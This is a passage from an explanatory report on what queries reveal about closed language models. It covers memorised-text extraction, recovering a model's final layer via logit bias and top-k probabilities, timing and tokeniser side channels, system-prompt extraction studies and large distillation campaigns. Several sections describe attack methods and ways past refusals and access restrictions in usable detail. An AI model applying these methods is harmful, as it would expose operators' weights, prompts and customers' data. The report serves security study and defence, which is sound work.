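Extraction avoids most of these problems. A model can reproduce a long, distinctive passage only if it memorized a copy from its training data. Membership inference is still useful when extraction fails, for example with a medical record that influenced the model but that the model cannot recite. Membership inference gives much better evidence when the text is an artificial canary made of random characters, because only training on the canary would make it predictable to the model.

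### Measuring the risk through an API

Extraction and membership inference are easier to measure with token probabilities, which let a researcher calculate how likely a model is to produce a passage even if it never does so during the test. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a paper on measuring extraction risk in APIs, OpenAI gives customers no access to GPT-5's token probabilities and no control over how the model picks tokens, whereas Google's Gemini API returns the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens.

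Without probabilities, a researcher has to sample many outputs and count the successes. If a model produces a certain passage with probability *q*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a passage appears on average once in 1,000 outputs, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A short test could easily miss it, although a service with millions of users might produce it every day. Hiding output probabilities therefore means attackers need more queries, but it also makes a company's claims about memorisation harder for outsiders to check.

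Tests that count only exact matches understate the risk of extraction, because a page with one changed word is still recognisable. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* therefore also counts close matches, which most earlier studies did not.

All the closed models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have replaced most of them. The rates may be higher or lower for current models, which are often larger but may also have better safeguards.

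### Deduplication and output filters

Removing repeated text before training, known as deduplication, did not reduce extraction in the one direct comparison that Nasr and colleagues made, even though repetition encourages memorisation. They used Pythia, which comes in versions trained on The Pile with and without duplicate documents. They extracted 1,313,758 different passages from the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on deduplicated data and 1,281,172 from the one trained on the original data. The 1.4-billion-parameter models showed a similarly small difference in the same direction.

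One possible reason is that the same passage can appear in many otherwise different documents, such as a software licence at the top of thousands of programs. Removing duplicate documents would leave all these copies in place. The comparison does not rule out a benefit from removing repeated passages within documents.

After training, developers can add output filters, which block replies that match protected text. During the book experiments, Google's filter in the Gemini API returned an empty reply when it detected recitation of copyrighted material. Liu and colleagues report that filters lowered some of Gemini's scores, but Gemini still produced long passages in both studies. A filter also needs a list of text to block, and no developer can list every private detail in trillions of tokens.

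Filters and refusals do not remove anything from the weights. Liu and colleagues could see this in Llama-3.1-405B because Meta published versions from before and after post-training. The earlier version readily reproduced books, while the later one reproduced almost nothing. After they fine-tuned the later version on novels by Haruki Murakami, it reproduced most of what the earlier one had. An operator that offers fine-tuning therefore cannot rely on refusals alone to prevent extraction.

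### Extraction as evidence in copyright cases

AI companies have denied that their models contain copies of their training data. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". The extraction of a nearly complete novel from a model is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of that statement, although the model stores the text as numbers rather than as a readable file.

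Whether this breaks the law depends on the country and the case. In the United States, companies rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission, particularly when the new use has a different purpose. Ahmed and colleagues describe two US cases that authors brought against Anthropic (*Bartz*) and Meta (*Kadrey*). The judges in both cases found that training can be fair use, with limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had not produced convincing evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books.

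A German court went further in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a music rights society. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court ruled that text a model outputs and text it has memorised can both be infringing copies. OpenAI had appealed by the time the study appeared. If the ruling stands, extraction could help prove infringement in Germany by showing that the model itself contains a copy, even if ordinary users never see the text.

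A court could also treat a novel that a model reproduces on a simple request differently from one it reproduces only after someone defeats its safeguards. The book experiments include both cases, since Gemini and Grok complied with the first request while Claude and GPT-4.1 did not.

Cooper reports that people involved in current or possible lawsuits have asked about using *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* as evidence, and warns against relying on its headline figures. Cooper also distinguishes memorisation from market substitution (whether people could use the output instead of buying the book). A model may have memorised a whole novel and still be a poor substitute for it if recovering the text takes hundreds of requests and costs more than a paperback. Cooper therefore considers it a serious omission that Liu and colleagues do not report what their experiments cost.

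## Can queries reveal a closed model's architecture and weights?

Queries can recover some of a closed model's weights, as well as memorised text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the hidden dimension of five OpenAI models and copied the whole final layer of two of them. OpenAI permitted the experiments and confirmed the dimensions were correct. The attack relied on two API features that OpenAI and Google have since restricted.

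### Why a model's outputs reveal its hidden dimension

A language model turns a prompt into a hidden vector **g**, which is a list of *h* numbers. Its final layer then converts this vector into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, using a table of weights **W** with one row per token and *h* columns:

**z** = **W** · **g**

To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in **g** and adds the results.

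The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden dimension. Meta's LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so it computes 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers. The logits therefore cannot all vary independently, and an outsider who sees enough of them can work out the hidden dimension.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. An attacker sends it three prompts and sees only the last three columns of this table:

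| Token | Row of **W** | Prompt A, **g** = (2, 1) | Prompt B, **g** = (1, 3) | Prompt C, **g** = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 2) | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| ran | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |

Each logit for prompt C is twice the logit for A minus the logit for B. For "the", 2 × 4 − 7 = 1, and for "ran", 2 × 3 − (−1) = 7. Prompt C therefore adds no new information, and neither would any further prompt, because every output of this model is a combination of the outputs for A and B. The attacker concludes that the hidden dimension is two.

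With thousands of prompts, an attacker can count the independent directions using singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how far a set of vectors extends along each of several perpendicular directions. These measurements are called singular values, and the number of them above zero is the number of independent directions. In the example, the singular values are about 10.9, 7.8 and 0, so there are two independent directions.

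Rounding errors in a real model leave the surplus singular values slightly above zero, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the values suddenly drop. They tested this on six open models with up to 65 billion parameters, and for five the estimate was within about one of the true dimension. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because at normal numerical precision the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

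To find the model's hidden dimension, *h*, the attacker needs more than *h* prompts, but only needs logits for slightly more than *h* tokens per prompt. This takes far fewer logits than copying the layer.

### Recovering the final layer

The logits for prompts A and B also contain a disguised copy of **W**. Side by side, they form a table **Q** with five rows and two columns, and

**Q** = **W** · **G**

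where the columns of **G** are the two hidden vectors, (2, 1) and (1, 3). For example, the row for "the" changes from (1, 2) to

(1 × 2 + 2 × 1, 1 × 1 + 2 × 3) = (4, 7).

The attacker has **Q** but does not know **G**, and cannot work it out from the logits. A model that used **Q** as its final layer, with its hidden vectors adjusted to match, would produce exactly the same outputs:

**W** · **g** = (**W** · **G**) · (**G**⁻¹ · **g**)

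For prompt C, the adjusted hidden vector is (2, −1) instead of (3, −1). The logit for "the" is still 1, since it was originally 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1 and is 4 × 2 + 7 × (−1) = 1 after the adjustment. This is why researchers say the attack recovers the layer "up to symmetries". In a real attack, singular value decomposition combines many more outputs to produce a more precise version of **Q**.

Carlini and colleagues found a way to narrow down **G**. Most language models rescale the hidden vector just before the final layer, which places all the hidden vectors on a sphere. An attacker can use this to recover **W** up to a rotation or reflection. The researchers demonstrated this on a model with 14 million parameters, but it would be impractical for large ones. With a hidden dimension of 1,024, it would require about 526,000 complete sets of logits, and the computing time can grow with the sixth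 power of the dimension.

The researchers also proved that logits alone cannot identify **W** exactly in standard designs. An attacker might get further if the operator stores each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, as many do to save memory. Each weight could then take only a few values, which would rule out most candidates for **W**. But finding the one that fits is a very hard problem in general, and the researchers left it to future work.

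### Reconstructing logits from a few probabilities

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to a chosen token's logit before the model calculated probabilities. According to OpenAI's help page, this number can range from −100, which usually bans the token, to 100, which usually forces the model to choose it.

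Suppose the toy model's API returns only the two most likely tokens. For prompt A, "the" comes first with a logit of 4, and the attacker wants to know the logit of "cat", which is 2. The attacker adds a bias of 10 to "cat", raising its logit to 12. The API now returns log-probabilities of −0.0006 for "cat" and −8.0006 for "the". The difference is 8. Subtracting the bias of 10 gives −2, so the original logit of "cat" was 2 below that of "the".

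If *y* is a returned log-probability, *z* an original logit, *B* the bias, *i* the token of interest and *R* the reference token, then

*zᵢ* − *z_R* = *yᵢ* − *y_R* − *B*

Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every logit, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The attacker learns only these differences, but they are enough to determine the model's output, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

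When each reply includes five probabilities, one query can compare four tokens with the reference token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for one prompt. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by setting the biases so that the model kept repeating one token while four others stayed in the top five. Each repetition lengthened the text and acted as a new prompt, so one query revealed logits for several prompts.

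### Results on OpenAI's models

The researchers attacked five models that OpenAI offered in January 2024. Two of them, ada and babbage, belonged to the older GPT-3 family.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
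| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions. It asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5-turbo, which customers were still using. The paper's text says the layer-copying attack worked on all five models, but the notes to its results say the researchers did not run it on the last three, to protect the weights. The often-quoted $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo is therefore an estimate, and applies only to the "instruct" version. The chat version was more expensive, at least partly because its API added about seven tokens to every query.

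The researchers chose the **G** that best aligned their copies of the ada and babbage weights with the real ones, then compared the two. The typical error was no more than 0.0007, whereas random weights would have been off by about 0.02 in the open models. They then deleted all the data from the attack.

Before deleting the data, the researchers used the ada and babbage outputs to infer another design detail. Language models commonly rescale the hidden vector with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, which removes one dimension. When the researchers subtracted the average output from each output, the number of dimensions fell by one, as expected with LayerNorm. This matches public information, because GPT-3 took most of its design from GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm. The researchers could not repeat the test on GPT-3.5-turbo because they had already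 deleted that model's data.

### An independent estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and published an estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of token probabilities in February 2024. The API sometimes gave slightly different probabilities for the same query, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They told the copies apart by the gap between the two most likely tokens, which differed from copy to copy.

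The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, arguing that developers traditionally choose powers of two and that faulty outputs would raise the estimate; 504 corrupted outputs would make a dimension of 4,096 look like 4,600. In tests on smaller open models, the drop came exactly at the model's actual dimension.

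The argument from powers of two is weak because some models have dimensions that aren't powers of two. The confirmed dimension of babbage-002 is 1,536, and some LLaMA models use 5,120 or 6,656. OpenAI has confirmed only the unpublished numbers that Carlini's team found, and those came from different versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, so outsiders cannot use them to check the estimate of 4,096.

Finlayson and colleagues then guessed that GPT-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a dimension of 4,096 have about that many. The total could be much higher if the model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters process each token. The guess assumes that the uncertain dimension estimate is correct and that OpenAI chose typical proportions, and OpenAI has not confirmed the parameter count either.

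The two teams also viewed the weakness differently. Carlini's team treated it as a security flaw, while Finlayson and colleagues argued that it could help customers hold providers to account. The set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature, because even neighbouring saved copies from the same training run have different sets. A customer could use the signature to check for unannounced changes:

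- If the logits change but the signature stays the same, the operator has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.
- If the signature changes completely, the operator has probably retrained the whole model.
- If the signature matches that of an open model, the operator is probably reselling that model, perhaps in breach of its licence.

A dishonest provider could avoid the last test by slightly fine-tuning the open model first.

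### What the attack did not recover

The final layer is a small part of a model. If the guesses about GPT-3.5-turbo were correct, its final layer would contain about 100,000 × 4,096 ≈ 410 million weights, or roughly 6% of the model's 7 billion. The final layer also cannot answer a prompt without the earlier layers that produce the hidden vector, so the attackers did not have a working copy of any model.

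The researchers could not simply repeat the attack on the layer before the final one. The algebra works because the final layer only multiplies and adds. Earlier layers also contain nonlinear steps, and a single one defeats the method, according to the researchers' blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, though it might help with other attacks. Finlayson and colleagues likewise thought knowing the dimension would not help a competitor improve its own model. A competitor that wants the model's abilities would probably gain more from distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

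The result matters mainly because it showed that exact parameters can be recovered from a commercial language model at all. Earlier methods for copying a neural network precisely worked only on small networks of a particular type and required the attacker to make tiny numerical changes to the input. An attacker cannot do this with a language model, because it takes whole tokens as input.

### How OpenAI and Google changed their APIs

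Carlini's team told the affected companies about the attack in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic did not have to change anything because its API had never offered logit bias.

OpenAI kept both features but separated them. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a customer noted that the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned probabilities. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, OpenAI began returning the 20 most likely tokens instead of five at about the same time.

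The change affected customers who used the two features together for ordinary purposes. For example, someone using a model to answer multiple-choice questions could previously add a large bias to the letters A to E and get the probability of each. After the change, words such as "The" or "Option" might take some of the places in the list, and an unlikely letter might be missing. Removing logit bias would have harmed customers more, because they also use it to ban words or keep the model to a fixed format.

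An attacker can still recover logits without seeing any probabilities if the API accepts a bias and lets customers set the model to always choose its most likely token. For prompt A, the toy model answers "the" until the bias on "cat" exceeds 2, then answers "cat". The attacker can find this switching point by trying different biases, and it equals the difference between the two logits. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the attack that used five probabilities.

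Finlayson and colleagues warn that this extra cost may not last. Once someone has mapped the outputs a model can produce, some of the logits from a new output determine the rest. In the toy example, an attacker who already has the outputs for A and B needs only two logits for prompt C to calculate the other three. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a dimension of 4,096, each new output would require about 24 times fewer logits. One attacker could also publish the map for others to use.

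Another possible loophole is to use the bias to force the model to choose a rare token, then read that token's unbiased probability. A user in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI hides the probabilities of chosen tokens outside the top 20, which would close this loophole. OpenAI has not confirmed this there.

Carlini and colleagues considered several other defences:

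- An operator could replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. This would stop the attack but also prevent customers from making smaller adjustments.
- A developer could redesign the final layer so that the logits no longer depend on so few numbers. This would add a lot of computation and require a new model design.
- An operator could add random noise to the logits, which would also make them less useful to customers.
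- An operator could add fake dimensions to the final layer. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look as though it had 1,024 dimensions instead of 768, with too little effect on the logits to matter.

Because of this last defence, an outsider cannot be sure that a dimension measured through an API is real unless the operator confirms it. Storing weights at lower precision does not hide the dimension, which the researchers found to be the same for LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

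### Which APIs still return token probabilities in 2026?

Access varies by company and model. Some of the evidence comes from customers' posts on company forums, which describe what worked on a particular day and may be out of date.

- **Anthropic:** The Claude API returns no token probabilities, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability*.
- **OpenAI:** *Beyond Indistinguishability* reports that GPT-4 returns the top 20 and GPT-5 none, while Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models returns the top five. Later models are less consistent. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a customer obtained probabilities from both models by turning off reasoning, but not when also requesting replies in a fixed data format. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a customer got the top 20 from GPT-5.4.
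- **Google:** Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced token probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI service. But J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that those two models do not return them, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another customer describes requests that worked on preview models until the service began to reject them.

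OpenAI's newest models may offer even less. Customers say that OpenAI does not provide probabilities for text produced with reasoning switched on. If this also applies to GPT-6.1 Sol, the model returns no probabilities, because OpenAI's guide says it has no setting to switch reasoning off. The forum posts do not show whether Google and OpenAI withheld probabilities to prevent attacks or for technical reasons.

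Without probabilities, honest customers lose a useful measure of the model's confidence. The customer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted to know how sure the model was when it sorted items into categories, and would have to estimate this by repeating each question, which costs more.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict attributes of a model's input from the model's logits. The classifiers did better than chance on many attributes that the query had not mentioned, even with only the top 20 logits and as few as 100 examples. An API that returns only the top 20 probabilities can therefore still reveal information about the input, though this result does not show that it reveals the weights.

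### What tokenisers reveal about training data

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can reveal what kinds of text its developer used to build it. Most language models use tokenisers built by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with individual bytes, then repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring units that appears most often in a collection of text and merges it into a new unit. The result is an ordered list of merges. Anyone who has this list can study it without querying the model.

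The order contains information because each merge was the most common one available at the time. Suppose that "th" makes up 3% of neighbouring pairs in English text and 0.5% in computer code, while a double space makes up 0.5% in English and 5% in code. If the tokeniser merged the double space before "th", the double space must have been at least as common in the developer's mixture. If *α* is the share of code, then

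5*α* + 0.5(1 − *α*) ≥ 0.5*α* + 3(1 − *α*)

which gives *α* ≥ 0.36, so at least 36% of the text was code. These percentages are invented, but a real tokeniser has many thousands of merges, and together they can narrow the answer to a small range.

*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used the order of merges to estimate the mixtures behind several commercial and open models. The method was accurate on tokenisers built from known mixtures, and many of its results for released models agreed with what developers had disclosed. It also produced new estimates:

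| Tokeniser | Estimated content |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 60% code |
| Claude | About 60% code |
| GPT-4o | 39% non-English text |
| Mistral NeMo | 47% non-English text |

These are the paper's inferences, not figures the companies have confirmed. They describe the text used to build the tokeniser, which may differ from the text used to train the model. A developer might include extra code or foreign-language text so that the tokeniser handles it efficiently, or reuse an old tokeniser for a new model. The 60% figure therefore does not show that Claude's training data was mostly code.

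### What response times reveal

The time an API takes to respond can reveal other customers' activity as well as the model's design. Many providers use prompt caching, which means they save part of the computation for a prompt so that they can answer faster if the same text is sent again. If customers share a cache, an unusually fast reply suggests that someone else has recently sent the same text. An attacker could therefore test a guess about another customer's prompt by sending it and timing the reply.

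*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests that distinguish the effect of prompt caching on response times from ordinary delays. The tests detected caches shared across all users at seven API providers, including OpenAI. An attacker would still need to guess another customer's text, so the danger is greatest for standard documents or prompts with only a few unknown details.

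The same measurements gave evidence that OpenAI's embedding model is a decoder-only transformer, which had not been public knowledge. In this design, each token's calculation depends only on the tokens before it, so a provider can reuse the work for a shared opening even if the rest of the text differs. In a model that reads in both directions, a change at the end affects the calculation for every earlier token, which prevents this reuse. Faster replies to texts with the same opening therefore point to a decoder-only design. Gu and colleagues present this as evidence from timing, not as something OpenAI confirmed.

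Someone with access to the provider's hardware, which ordinary API customers don't have, could learn much more. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research in which an attacker running programs on the same server as a model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers.

### Estimating model size from answers, speed or price

Outsiders also estimate a closed model's size from how well it answers questions. In 2021, for example, Leo Gao compared the test scores of OpenAI's models with published scores for models of known size. The method assumes that models with similar scores have similar numbers of parameters. A small model with better training data can match a larger one, so the method becomes less reliable as training improves.

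Speed is also an uncertain guide to a model's size. A larger model usually takes longer to produce each token on the same hardware, but outsiders rarely know what hardware a provider uses or how many requests it processes together. At best, speed reflects the number of parameters a model uses for each token, which in a mixture-of-experts model can be much smaller than the total.

Price is even less direct evidence, because it includes the provider's profit or subsidy. A price cut could mean the company has switched to a smaller model, bought more efficient hardware or started competing harder for customers. Finlayson and colleagues thought the falling cost of running GPT-3.5-turbo might reflect a change in its size or design, but they had no confirmation from OpenAI. Measuring the hidden dimension again after a price cut could have provided better evidence, although a smaller model can have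 the same hidden dimension if it has fewer layers.

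## Can queries reveal hidden instructions and reasoning, or copy a model's abilities?

A system prompt is usually easier to recover than training data because it is part of the model's input, and language models are good at copying from their input. The model does not need to have memorised the prompt in training. Developers train models to keep these instructions confidential, but this works only if the model refuses every request that would reveal them, however the user words it.

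### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model asked for its system prompt may make one up, so researchers ask many times in different ways. If the replies agree closely, the text probably comes from the model's input, because invented prompts would vary. A stronger check is to give the model a known prompt and compare its replies with the original.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, used both checks. They gave 11 language models prompts from three public collections and sent up to 105 requests for each prompt. They counted a prompt as recovered if

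(length of longest common subsequence) / (length of prompt) ≥ 0.9

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. By this measure, the attacks recovered 86.0% of the prompts from GPT-4 and 87.5% from GPT-3.5. Under a stricter test requiring every sentence to match exactly, the figures were 63.3% and 46.7%. Attacking one prompt on GPT-4 cost less than $1.

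The researchers also trained a classifier to estimate whether a reply contained the real prompt, based on how well the replies agreed. When the classifier was at least 90% confident, it was right more than 90% of the time for most models. An attacker could therefore usually tell whether the extraction had worked without seeing the original prompt.

A recovered prompt can also help identify the model behind a product. Zhang and colleagues gave the recovered prompt to six candidate models and picked the one whose answers most resembled the product's. This method identified the correct model for 71.7% of 60 test services, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

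The researchers then got past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots and recovered what appeared to be the system prompts. They could compare the result with a real prompt only for Claude 3, because a version of its prompt was public.

### Longer prompts and misleading scores

The prompts in the 2023 study were mostly short, but an agent's prompt may also describe its tools, procedures and safety rules. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an older extraction method on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest had about 100 tokens and described a character for the model to play. The most complex came from commercial products and could exceed 4,000 tokens. The method recovered less as the prompts became more complex.

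It also did worse when the researchers hid everything except the final answer. They describe what the user sees as

*y* = *f*(LLM(*x* | *θ*))

where *x* is the user's request, *θ* is the system prompt and *f* is any processing of the output before the user sees it. A simple chatbot shows the output unchanged. An agent may show only an action, such as a click on a button, which reveals much less about *θ*. A new method designed for these conditions did better than the older ones, so complexity makes extraction harder without preventing it.

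Li and colleagues also found that common measures of success can be misleading. In one example, the real prompt tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that tells the agent to refuse all three tasks scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared words in the same order, while a reworded version with the same meaning scores only 27. The refusal version would also pass the 90% test above, because it is missing only one of the original words. Word-for-word copies rarely contain such errors, but many newer attacks return descriptions of a prompt instead of its text.

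*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 100% success rate on 41 commercial models in January 2026. An attempt counted as successful if repeated attempts produced similar enough descriptions of the system prompt, so the 100% figure measures agreement between descriptions, not their accuracy. Only about 2% of the results were word-for-word text, and 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general commitments to being helpful, honest and harmless.

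The researchers checked some results against real prompts, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.89 for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, whose prompt is public. For two coding agents, it was 0.87 (Google's Gemini CLI) and 0.67 (OpenAI's Codex CLI). In tests with known prompts, agreement between attempts had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy.

We can infer little from that correlation about models with no hidden prompt. Zheng and colleagues reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many developers' models. Customers normally supply the system prompt themselves in these requests, so some of the models may have had no hidden prompt to reveal. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong company as their developer, and six did so persistently. A company is unlikely to put a rival's name in its system prompt, so these models were probably repeating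 something from their training.

Telling a model not to reveal its prompt gave little protection. In a controlled test on four leading models, the average similarity between the recovered and real prompts was 0.719 with no defence and 0.676 with a simple instruction to keep the prompt secret. Adding a detailed description of known attacks reduced the average to 0.587. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction slightly raised the similarity.

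### Should operators rely on secrecy?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that operators cannot keep system prompts secret with current technology. If they are right, operators should write prompts as though every user will read them, store passwords and customer data elsewhere, and use ordinary software to enforce important limits. For example, a user who learns that a shopping assistant may refund up to $50 gains little if the payment system rejects larger refunds.

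Some companies already publish system prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared leaked prompts with published ones and found that the leaked text consisted mainly of operating instructions, not statements of values or rules about refusals. Publishing such text may be harmless for a company that sells its own model. It is riskier for a small firm whose product is little more than a good prompt on someone else's model, because a competitor with the prompt could copy the product.

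A disclosed prompt can also help attackers by revealing the exceptions to a safety rule or the tools an agent can use. Li and colleagues measure this benefit as the difference in a later attack's success rate with and without the recovered prompt. On agents, their extraction method raised this difference by an average of 30.5% compared with earlier methods. Operators therefore have good reason to make extraction difficult, but should not rely on that difficulty for security.

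### Claude's character document

In late 2025, Claude user Richard Weiss noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes included a section called "soul_overview" when it described its instructions. He then recovered an internal document that was not in the system prompt. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) reports that the recovered text had about 14,000 tokens and described Claude's character, values and safety rules.

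Anthropic had trained Claude on the document, so Claude reproduced it from its weights, as it had reproduced novels in the book experiments. But Weiss had no original to compare with the result. He says he checked it by regenerating one response ten times, and the only difference was a missing remark in brackets (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Such close agreement is unlikely if a model is inventing text and choosing its tokens partly at random. Even if it chose the same token 99% of the time at every step, the chance of repeating a 1,000-token passage exactly would be

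0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%.

The check is weaker if the model always picks its most likely token, because it could then repeat an invention word for word.

Futurism quotes Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, as confirming that the text was "based on a real document" and that "we did train Claude on it", including in supervised learning. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate.

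Anthropic published a full "constitution" for Claude on 21 January 2026 and gave up nearly all copyright in it. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it has more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times as many as the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. It is about two and a half times as long as the text Weiss recovered, so it cannot be used to check his version word for word.

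The case shows that a model can reveal a long document that its developer never published. It is weak evidence about the risk to an ordinary private document, because Anthropic used this one to shape the model's behaviour and may have trained on it many times.

### Hidden reasoning

Operators often hide a model's reasoning or show only a summary. One reason is that most users want the answer and not pages of working. Another is competition, because a rival's model can learn more from the steps that solve a maths problem than from the answer, which may be a single number.

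Anthropic has caught other companies trying to recover Claude's reasoning. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an AI lab that tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

When asked in this way, a model may repeat its hidden reasoning, but it may also write new steps or make up ones that could have led to an answer it has already given. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that, in an earlier campaign, the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude for the reasoning behind completed answers. Only the operator can compare the model's response with its hidden reasoning.

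This matters more to a researcher who wants to know how a closed model reached its answer than to a competitor collecting training data. Clear steps that lead to a correct answer can be useful for training even if the model didn't originally follow them.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor with access only to a closed model's API could proceed as follows:

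1. It collects prompts that cover the abilities it wants, such as fixing software or solving maths problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It removes refusals and, where it can check them, wrong answers.
4. It fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining replies.

The last step lowers the student's perplexity on the teacher's replies, and it doesn't require the teacher's token probabilities. If the teacher continues a sentence with "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time, a large sample of replies will contain roughly that mixture, and the student can learn it. Access to the probabilities would provide the same information with fewer queries.

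The teacher can also write new exercises or grade the student's answers, and the grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Distillation copies the teacher's behaviour but not its weights, and the student can have a different size and design. Unlike a copied final layer, the student can answer prompts, but its abilities may differ from the teacher's on subjects the collected replies did not cover. It may also pick up traits the competitor did not intend to copy, as research on subliminal learning showed for closely related models.

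### The accusations of 2026

US companies say Chinese competitors have done this on a very large scale. In a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek's employees of getting round its access restrictions. A Reuters report in The News quotes OpenAI as saying that they disguised the source of their requests and wrote programs to collect outputs for distillation. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes another part of the letter, where OpenAI says Chinese companies had moved beyond collecting reasoning and now combined artificial training data, large-scale data cleaning and preference training.

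Google made similar accusations that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic followed on 23 February with the most detailed figures. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Abilities targeted |
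|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and information from other firms. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

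In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that the campaign involved almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In its September report, Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

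The September report named seven companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's totals for three others: over 23 million exchanges for Moonshot, over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days, and over 3.4 million for Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

The report also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek collected training data by forwarding their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot then presented Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model, according to Infobae. Forwarding the requests would have exposed customers' personal and business information to a company they had not chosen to deal with.

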